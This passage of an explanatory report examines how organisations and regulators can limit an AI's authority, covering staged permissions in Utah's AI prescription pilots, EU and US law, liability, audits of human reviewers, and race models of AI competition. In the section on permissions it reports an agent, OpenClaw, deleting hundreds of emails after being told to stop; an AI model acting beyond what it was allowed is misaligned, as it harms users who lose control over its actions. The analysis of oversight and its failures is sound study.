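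They also fitted their equation for skill to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent delegation. The fit was close, but many other things changed in those countries over the same two decades. The test also took the level of delegation as given, so it provides little evidence about whether falling skill leads people to delegate more.

An organisation can replace some of the chosen numbers with its own. The furniture maker's clerk already matches 30 invoices a month before seeing the assistant's notes. The managers could plant a few false bank accounts among these invoices and a few among those the clerk checks with the notes in view. If the clerk caught 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, the assistant would be making the clerk less careful. The managers could then hide the notes until the clerk had checked the account number, so they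 would not need a worse assistant.

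## How can an organisation decide which actions an AI may take?

The furniture maker's assistant may pay a known supplier €300 without asking, but it needs the clerk's approval to pay a new account. A single decision about the assistant as a whole would be too strict for the first payment or too loose for the second. An organisation should instead list the actions an AI could take, with a size limit on each, and decide about them one at a time.

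### Five questions about each action

1. Can someone undo the action, how fast, and at what cost? If people can reverse a mistake cheaply before it does harm, the AI can usually act directly and a person can check afterwards. A delay can make some actions reversible.
2. How large could the loss be, and how many people would share it? The estimate should include the same mistake repeated in every similar case until someone notices. A cap on the daily total keeps it down.
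3. Does a person have the time and information to judge the action? Ten seconds and one dense line of code are not enough.
4. Does that person catch errors that the AI and any automated checks miss? Managers can find out by planting errors, as Anthropic did.
5. What happens if someone withdraws the AI? If the work can't wait and nobody could do it by hand, the organisation needs a fallback before it hands over more.

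An AI can act directly when its mistakes would be easy to reverse, or small and capped. When a mistake would be serious and permanent, the choice depends mostly on the person overseeing the AI. A reviewer who understands the proposal and catches a good share of the errors should approve or reject it, if the break-even rule shows that the review is worthwhile. If a good decision needs information that only a person can gather, the AI should only advise. If the reviewer catches almost no errors, the organisation needs a different safeguard, or should not use the AI for that action.

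The hardest case is an action that can't be undone and that no one has time to review. Letting the AI act without approval then makes sense only if waiting would usually be worse than the AI's mistakes and if engineers have thoroughly tested a narrow action, as they did with the F-16's automatic pull-up.

Suppose a bank has an AI that detects fraud as accurately as its investigators do. The AI could refuse a suspicious card payment or close a customer's account.

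| | Refusing a card payment | Closing an account |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, the customer confirms the payment and tries again | Only partly, because rent and wages may already have failed to go through |
| Size and spread of the loss | Usually an inconvenience, but a fault could refuse thousands of payments in an hour | Serious for each customer, and a fault could affect many similar customers |
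| Time and information | A second or two | Several days, and an investigator can phone the customer |
| Does a person catch the AI's errors? | Nobody has time to | In a test, investigators cleared 14 of 20 honest customers whom the AI had wrongly suspected |
| If the bank withdraws the AI | Simple spending rules take over | Investigators continue more slowly |
| Decision | Direct action, with an alarm if refusals rise sharply | Advisory role |

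Having the AI decide which accounts to close and an investigator approve each decision would be a poor choice. The best evidence is often the customer's own explanation, and an investigator who is handed a finished decision may never ask for it. The bank also owes the customer reasons from someone who can change the outcome. Meanwhile, the bank could let the AI freeze large outgoing transfers for a day, which is a separate action that needs its own assessment.

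### A bank laboratory's scoring protocol

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, sets out a more formal procedure. Each job role goes through five "gates" in order and stops at the first one it fails.

| Gate | Passes if | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | Keep the human role |
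| Loss of tacit knowledge | Score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Loss of resilience | Score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulatory exposure | Score below 0.70 | The AI acts and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust and morale | Score below 0.70 | The AI assists and a person decides |

Each of the four risk scores is a weighted sum of three parts, each scaled from 0 to 1. The score for tacit knowledge, the judgment people gain from experience and can't fully write down, is

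0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is how much of the judgment someone could write down as rules, irreversibility is how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild, and criticality is how much depends on it. A role that passes every gate still goes to human supervision if the weighted average of the four risks reaches 0.60, so several moderate risks can together be enough to require supervision.

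In the paper's invented examples, invoice entry has an average score of 0.10 and the organisation automates it. Senior architecture review scores 0.80 on tacit knowledge and stays with people. Coaching by managers fails only on trust and morale, so the AI assists with it.

The protocol makes organisations consider losses that an ordinary cost comparison omits, but it is an incomplete guide to how much authority an AI should have. Its scores don't account for how often the AI is wrong, whether anyone can undo its mistakes, or whether supervisors catch them. The order of the gates can also perversely give the AI more authority when a role carries an additional risk. If a role fails only on trust, a person makes the decision. If the same role also has high regulatory exposure, it fails the earlier gate and the AI acts under supervision.

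Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the protocol's weights and thresholds by consensus within the laboratory. Their study comparing its outputs with past automation decisions has no results yet. They acknowledge that two analysts could score the same role differently and that a company could adjust the settings to justify cutting costs. To address such adjustments, they propose a signed record of every change.

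The protocol also includes a useful check on the combined effect of decisions made action by action. Each step in a process may be safe to automate by itself, but automating enough of them may leave nobody who can do the whole job. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues therefore add up the working time in the automated steps and issue a warning when it reaches 80% of the total, unless a regulator requires human involvement in at least one step. That exception seems too generous, because a person who signs one form a day may be no better able to take over the other steps.

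### Utah's prescription renewals

An organisation often can't tell whether people catch an AI's errors until it has used the AI for a while. Staged permission addresses this by letting the AI do more as evidence comes in. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, is a well-documented example.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside state rules for a company to see how a product performs. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft, and the state announced the programme in January 2026.

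A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI compares the prescription with pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

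Under the original plan, a physician would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would still review every renewal, but after it reached the pharmacy. After that, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

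Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months, released in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious. So out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72, and neither physician agreed with about two of those.

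Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgments, and the sample was small. A second physician reviewed cases where the first had not agreed with the AI, which could only raise the agreement rate. Nobody reports a similar review of the 91% that the first physician accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The slides also announce an independent evaluation.

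Even independent reviewers would miss some errors if they had only the information the AI had collected. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) noted that pharmacy records lack laboratory results and hospital notes, which matter most in treating chronic illness. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their full records rather than requiring them to. Ordinary prescription renewals often happen without those records too, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude people who most need the service.

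The same memorandum shows why "renewing a prescription" is too broad a category. Renewing an allergy tablet by mistake rarely does much harm, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The office proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list of about 190 medicines, and has since done so. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed that patients answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, and that any worrying answer send the case to a physician. These patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year.

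### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal calls for a clinical reassessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

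The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal, and it offered to review the data with the board. This was a fair answer for the first phase, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when renewals would reach patients before any physician had seen them. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards. But in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the health law professor Mello (2026) argued that patients face real obstacles to seeing a physician and that the pilot deserves analysis, "not dismissal out of hand".

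Liability is less settled than the state's assurances suggest. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office's May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice provision and lifting the cap for renewals. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would.

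Every prescription renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician saw it in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for these physicians as unchanged. But in the 2025 agreement, the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI. This helps protect physicians from being blamed for AI errors they had little control over, but it also weakens the claim that someone with a licence at stake answers for each decision.

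The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. The office has since changed the rules so that the AI moves to the next phase separately for each group of medicines, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and according to the office's FAQ, the office must decide whether to continue it.

### The acne programme

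In October 2026 Utah added more health pilots, including one in which an AI from Nolla Health starts new treatments. The AI may diagnose and treat only mild to moderate acne in adults, using approved creams and gels. It may not prescribe oral drugs, and it must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

The programme is less autonomous at the start than reports of "AI-issued" prescriptions suggest. According to the office's FAQ, two independent physicians must first approve every prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one physician, who approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. It says that the AI then prescribes alone for 500 patients, with a physician checking the results daily. The table follows the state's FAQ.

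| | Doctronic's 2025 agreement | Acne programme |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A physician reviews every renewal beforehand | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand |
| Second stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, each week |
| Third stage | Physicians check 5–10% a month | Physicians check at least 10% a month |
| Condition for leaving the first stage | 250 patients, with no stated pass mark | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases |

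A hard stop is a rule that forces the AI to hand a case to a person. The acne programme's conditions are clearer, but whether an AI meets the 95% threshold still depends on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's results would fail if only agreement with the first physician counted (91%) and pass if agreement with either physician counted (97%).

### Evidence for moving up or down a stage

An AI that agrees with physicians about prescription renewals doesn't necessarily benefit patients, since both may renew a blood-pressure drug that stopped working a year ago. Patients benefit if they miss fewer doses or stay healthier than they would have with ordinary renewals.

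The state promised to track such outcomes but left most of the measures for later phases. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* therefore reported no robust evidence on benefits. The state could reduce human review before it knows how much patients benefit. It could learn more by randomly assigning some patients to the AI and others to ordinary renewals while physicians still check everything.

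The same update reported no serious safety incidents, which is reassuring but limited evidence. When n independent cases produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate p. It comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%. With no dangerous recommendations in 250 cases, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. An AI that made one dangerous recommendation in every 1,000 cases would have a 78% chance of making none in 250 cases, but would make about 100 over 100,000 renewals.

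The rule works only if reviewers count dangerous recommendations before correcting them. When a physician can stop a bad renewal, the absence of injured patients reflects the physician's work as well as the AI's. Utah was right to require 250 renewals in each group, because 250 spread over about 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug. But the new rule counts prescriptions, and one patient may have several, so the cases are less independent than the formula assumes.

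Rare errors are harder to find in later stages. Suppose one in 1,000 renewals is dangerous and physicians check 10% of renewals at random. They would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one. By then the AI would have issued about 30,000 renewals, about 30 of them dangerous. Physicians should therefore check renewals of high-risk drugs more often than those of allergy tablets, and the state should also look for harm in hospital records.

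An AI should move up a stage only if it meets pass marks the regulator set beforehand and outside reviewers confirm the results without first seeing the AI's recommendation. The regulator should also plant some unsafe renewals to check whether the physicians notice them.

Reducing an AI's autonomy should require much less evidence than increasing it, because an unnecessary return to full review usually causes only delay and extra work. In the acne programme, a severe adverse event or critical system failure automatically returns every prescription to human review. The 2025 Doctronic agreement had no such automatic step, though the state could end the agreement at any time.

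After changing an AI, an organisation should also repeat at least some of the earlier stages of review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many escalations too cautious. That might spare patients a needless wait, but the earlier results would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

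Before each expansion of what the AI may do, the state also needs to know what patients would do if the AI were gone the next day. Utah pharmacists can already provide an emergency refill of most prescriptions they have on file, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. That would give many patients a month to find a physician, though that may be too short where new patients wait several months for an appointment.

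## How can a limit on an AI's authority be enforced?

If an organisation lets its AI prepare payments but not send them, the most dependable way to enforce that limit is to give the AI no means of sending them. Laws, liability and audits work less directly, by giving the people who run the AI reasons to keep the limit in place.

### Permissions and instructions

The furniture maker's bank could issue two logins, one that lets the assistant create payments and one that lets the clerk release them. If the assistant tries to release a payment, the bank's software rejects the attempt, whatever the reason for it. The limit holds even if the assistant misinterprets its task or acts on a fraudster's letter.

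Models usually follow instructions such as "always ask before paying", but an instruction is only text the model reads, and it can't block an action if the model doesn't follow it. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted hundreds of emails from an AI safety researcher's inbox although she repeatedly told it to stop. The agent had run out of working memory and compressed its history, and the compressed version left out the instruction to ask before acting. If the agent had only had permission to read and label emails, it could not have deleted any.

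A separate check on each action is stronger than an instruction but weaker than a missing permission. The newsletter writer Nemuri describes an agent that could choose a trade and work out its size but not place the order. A safety layer blocked the order because general encouragement was "not specific authorization". The layer also stopped the agent from merging code into the main branch and from emailing the newsletter. These decisions depended on interpreting what Nemuri had agreed to, and such checks can be wrong, as Anthropic's was about 11% of the planted commands. A login that can't place trades requires no interpretation, but it also blocks trades Nemuri would have wanted.

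Safin and Balta list three ways to limit an agent's authority: choosing which tools it gets, restricting what it can do with them, and saving its changes as drafts before they become final. One of their examples is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page, but can't change any official record.

They also distinguish two kinds of pause. A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. An escalation happens only when the agent judges that it needs help, so it gives no protection when the agent is confident and wrong. The furniture maker needs a checkpoint before a payment to a new bank account.

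Permissions work only if people set them correctly, and people can get this wrong, as when a configuration error connected Claude models to the internet. Permissions also don't bind the people who control them. A manager who is tired of delays can give the assistant a login with more access in a few minutes. The company could require two people to agree to any such change and have the bank keep a record of it, but the company's owners could drop that rule too, so only an outside authority can hold them to a limit.

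### What the law covers

The main European and American rules differ in whom they bind and what they forbid.

| Rule | Who must comply | What counts as a breach | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | Supplying a system that people can't properly monitor, override or stop | None, as it does not apply until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | Assigning oversight to people without the necessary training, authority or support | None, for the same reason |
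| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people using their data | Leaving a significant decision solely to software without a permitted ground or the required safeguards | Fines in Germany, mainly over poor explanations |
| US medical device law | Makers of medical software | Selling software that counts as a device without the required authorisation | Warning letters |
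| California's insurance law | Health insurers | Letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | No widely reported penalty |
| Illinois's therapy law | Therapists, and anyone who offers therapy to the public | Letting AI conduct therapy or make treatment decisions by itself | No widely reported penalty |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III), and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (Annex I).

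According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. Under Article 26, as the Commission's *Article 26* page explains, organisations that use the system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments left this last duty unchanged.

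Neither article generally requires a person to approve a system's actions in advance. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a high-risk system may act directly if competent people can monitor it and step in. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

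Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act neglects other causes of the bias, such as the work setting, by concentrating on suppliers. Awareness may not help much, because a clerk can know about automation bias and still have only ten seconds for each payment.

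These duties were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators fast-tracked the change so it would take effect before the original deadline.

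The duties don't cover a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring program in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties, as long as its design didn't change significantly. Once the duties apply, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

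### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the GDPR, which Noguera quotes in a note on a credit-scoring case, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, people can still ask for a human to review the decision and can contest it.

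According to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, an organisation can't avoid the rule on automated decisions just by having a person formally confirm them. The person must actually intervene and have real authority to decide.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a company that only gave advice, the German credit agency SCHUFA, whose scores banks used to decide on loans. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the banks followed the scores in almost all credit decisions, even where people took part. The court therefore treated the score as the automated decision. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner saw a parallel with AI systems, which also often prepare decisions for others. A system that officially only advises may therefore be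 treated in law as acting directly if people nearly always follow its recommendations.

Two German fines show how regulators have used the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Enforcement Tracker records that Berlin's regulator fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023. Software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history, who then asked for the reasons. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the Hamburg regulator, HmbBfDI, announced a €492,000 fine on another financial company that had refused cards to several creditworthy customers. In both cases, the main problem was that the company had not properly explained its decisions. An inadequate explanation is probably easier to prove than a lack of human judgment, because the customer has the company's letter.

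Article 22 could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. An early draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament still had no agreed position four days later, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

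### American rules on care and insurance

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The software must support a health professional, work from medical information such as patient records, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses a scan or a heart trace doesn't qualify, even if a doctor always makes the final decision. The exemption therefore depends less on who decides than on whether that person can check the advice, and being able to check it also makes the advice safer.

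The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 guidance generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a medical device. In January 2026, the FDA said it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is convenient, but it gives a hurried doctor less to compare.

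The exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to do. A doctor who follows every suggestion without checking it breaks no FDA rule, and the maker may not have broken one either. The FDA's usual first step against an unauthorised product is a warning letter. In July 2025 it sent one to WHOOP, a fitness-band maker, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. That feature was for consumers, so the case didn't test the limit on advice to clinicians.

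State laws reserve some decisions for people more directly. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The law doesn't stop software from approving care, so an insurer can let it approve requests on its own but only advise on refusals. This division makes sense for patients, since a wrong refusal can do much more harm than a wrong approval.

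Illinois went further in August 2025 by restricting the use of AI in therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but the AI may not communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. It may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves the plan. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Self-help material is exempt, so the law's reach will depend largely on how the state distinguishes therapy from a "wellness" chatbot. A state can also waive its own rules, as Utah did for prescription renewals.

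### Liability and insurance

Liability law lets an organisation choose the limit on an AI's authority and makes it pay if that choice causes harm. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld permission to buy, and the airline could have asked a person to confirm. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

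Holding someone accountable for an agent's mistakes works best when the accountable party also controls the agent's permissions. If a clerk takes the blame for a wrong payment, the managers have little reason to give the clerk more time to check payments.

A company can still be liable for an AI that only gives advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the EU, a new directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. The furniture maker couldn't use it to recover €8,400 from the assistant's developer, and would have to rely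 on its contract instead.

Liability can also lead to the wrong limit. If a hospital fears lawsuits over mistaken prescriptions more than lawsuits over late ones, it has reason to keep a doctor involved, even if patients would do better without the delay.

Insurers could encourage limits by charging less for agents with less authority, but they would first have to estimate the risk. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed protocol, ARS, that would set aside funds, handle claims and trigger reimbursement when an agent fails. Its designers acknowledge that pricing the risk is the main obstacle. Some insurers prefer not to cover the risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from the insurance data company Verisk has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

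Permission limits make insurance easier to price, because an insurer can know the largest possible loss without knowing how often the agent fails. If the bank lets the assistant pay out at most €10,000 a day and the clerk checks the account every evening, a fault that goes unnoticed until the check can cost about €10,000, whereas without the cap it could empty the account.

### Audits and autonomy certificates

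Auditors can check that a limit exists and that people follow it. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, has told firms to scrutinise agents that may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", Fortune reports. An auditor can test some limits directly, by confirming that the assistant's login can't release a payment.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, which a third party would issue to an agent's developer to show how independently the agent is built to operate. Other developers and agents could rely on these certificates, which could be especially useful when agents deal with one another. A certificate would have practical force if, for example, a bank's system refused payment orders from any agent not certified for that kind of work.

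A useful certificate would have to state a level and list the actions it covers, with their limits. It should also lapse when the developer changes the model or its tools. The certificate would describe what the developer built, but the customer decides who approves the payments and how much time the approvers get.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many of these rules assume that a person can correct the AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. The policies then make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, since officials can point to the person who checks it. They also let agencies and software vendors shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

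The evidence since 2022 mostly supports the first part. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and radiologists in the chest X-ray study did not make better decisions on average with a more accurate AI. If a legislature permits a risky system only because someone will approve each action, a detection rate that low removes most of the justification for permitting it.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that people do better at some oversight tasks than at others. Participants in Yan's experiment, who read plain descriptions of an agent's actions, stopped 59.6% of the actions that went too far. That is a good reason to keep some human review, but it also supports Green's main demand that an agency show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

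Another reply is that people are owed reasons as well as accurate decisions. This is a strong argument for a right of appeal to a person with time and authority, but it doesn't justify having that person approve decisions in advance at a rate of hundreds an hour.

A law can address blame by putting the duty on the organisation. Article 26 requires the employer to give overseers training, authority and support, so if an overseer lacks them, that is evidence of the employer's breach. Whether this protects overseers in practice will remain unknown until regulators start enforcing it.

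Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and support any planned oversight with evidence. The public would have to review and approve the case before adoption. The most serious objection is that delay does harm if the algorithm would make fewer mistakes than the officials. A small trial under full human review could provide the evidence sooner for a narrow system with a well-measured error rate.

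### How to tell a decision from a signature

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is supposed to decide, but an inspector also needs to know whether that person can refuse without a manager's permission, and what happened to the last few people who refused.

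Logs are more useful if they record what the reviewer saw and opened as well as the final click. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, says the key questions about any large trade are who approved it, why, and on what assumptions. A log of the final click alone shows who approved the trade, but not why or on what assumptions.

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. A very short review time is good evidence that nobody read the file, but a long one proves little, since a reviewer can leave a case open while doing something else.

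Override rates are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be careless, or the AI may be nearly always right. Suppose earlier tests showed that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and the reviewer is supposed to catch half of those errors. The reviewer should then overrule about 1% of its decisions. The chance of no overrides in 500 cases would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so finding none would be strong evidence of rubber stamping. The inspector can't draw that conclusion without knowing the AI's error rate. Setting a target for overrides would be harmful, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good decisions at random.

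Planted errors avoid this problem because the inspector knows the right answers. The test should also include sound files. A reviewer who refuses 24 of 40 faulty files and 2 of 40 sound ones is exercising judgment. If the reviewer refuses only 3 of the faulty files and 2 of the sound ones, they are probably signing without checking. The files should describe invented people, so that no one loses a benefit when a reviewer fails the test.

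An inspector can also change the AI's recommendations to test whether reviewers merely follow them. In a benefits office, for example, two similar groups of reviewers could receive the same files, with the AI recommending approval to one group and refusal to the other. Some difference between the groups is reasonable, because good advice should influence people. But if 85% of reviewers refuse when the AI recommends refusal and only 10% refuse when it recommends approval, the AI is making most of the decisions. The inspector should then treat it as the decision-maker, even if the office's organization chart gives that role to the reviewers.

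## Can such limits survive competition?

An organisation with good reasons to make its AI wait for a person's approval may still drop that requirement because a rival has. Branwen expected competition to turn tools into agents in this way. Simple models show when this happens, and a few limits on automation have already come under pressure.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell assistants that pay invoices. Both require the customer's clerk to approve each payment, but either could let its assistant pay without approval. A company that drops the requirement while its rival keeps it takes s a year in business from that rival, because customers like the speed. It also causes expected harm of h a year, mostly through payments to fraudsters. The company bears only a share of that harm, x, in refunds and lawsuits, and other people bear the rest.

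Suppose s is €2 million, h is €5 million and x is 20%, so dropping the limit costs a company €1 million a year in harm. If both companies drop it, they are equally fast again and neither wins business from the other, but each still loses the €1 million. The table shows each company's yearly result in millions of euros, compared with both keeping the limit.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
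| A keeps the limit | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| A drops it | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gains €1 million by dropping it. If B drops it, A loses €2 million by keeping it and only €1 million by dropping it too. A therefore does better by dropping the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. When both drop it, each ends up €1 million worse off than if both had kept it, and other people bear another €8 million in harm. Both have this incentive to drop the limit whenever s is greater than x × h.

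Liability raises the share of the harm that a company bears. If removing the limit would win a company €2 million but cause €5 million of harm, both companies keep the limit once they bear more than 40% of the harm. At 50%, a company would pay €2.5 million to win €2 million. Liability doesn't deter a company if victims can't trace the harm to it, or if it is too small to pay. A company worth €1 million bears at most a fifth of a €5 million loss, whatever a court orders.

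A rule covering both companies adds a penalty for breaking the limit. If inspectors catch a breach with probability q and impose a fine F, a company keeps the limit when s is less than x × h + q × F. With a 25% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed €4 million. Both companies should welcome such a rule, since it saves each €1 million a year. But a competitor not covered by the rule could take business from both.

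Buyers can lower s. If customers with three quarters of the contested business insist on approval, dropping the limit wins only €500,000 and is no longer profitable. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models harsher buyers, with a firm earning nothing if it is exposed as unsafe. If each invoice company had €10 million of other business to lose, it would keep the limit whenever the chance of exposure was above 10%. Buyers will push for limits only if they suffer from the harm or care about those who do. A furniture maker that could lose its own money may ask for an approval button, but an insurer buying software that refuses other people's claims may not.

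The game also assumes that each company gains only at the other's expense. Suppose direct action also saves each company €1.5 million a year in running costs. Both are then €500,000 better off without the limit, so neither wants a common rule, although other people still bear €8 million in harm. But if customers saved more than €8 million in clerks' time, the limit would be a mistake and competition would usefully remove it.

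### Watching the rival

Companies usually face the same rival year after year, which gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose each keeps the limit as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. With the original numbers, a company that drops it first gains €1 million in the first year and loses €1 million in every later year. Keeping the limit is the better choice if the company values €1 next year at more than €0.50 now. If the rival takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to about €0.71.

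Most healthy companies would meet either condition, but one that may soon go bankrupt has little reason to care about later years. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour. Participants adjusted their choices to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were playing a game, not running companies, so the result is better evidence of how people react than of how often companies compromise safety.

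### When the winner takes everything

The threat of later retaliation is useless if one victory ends the competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

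A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity", e, measures how much the team minds losing. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the safety level

S = μ / (e × n)

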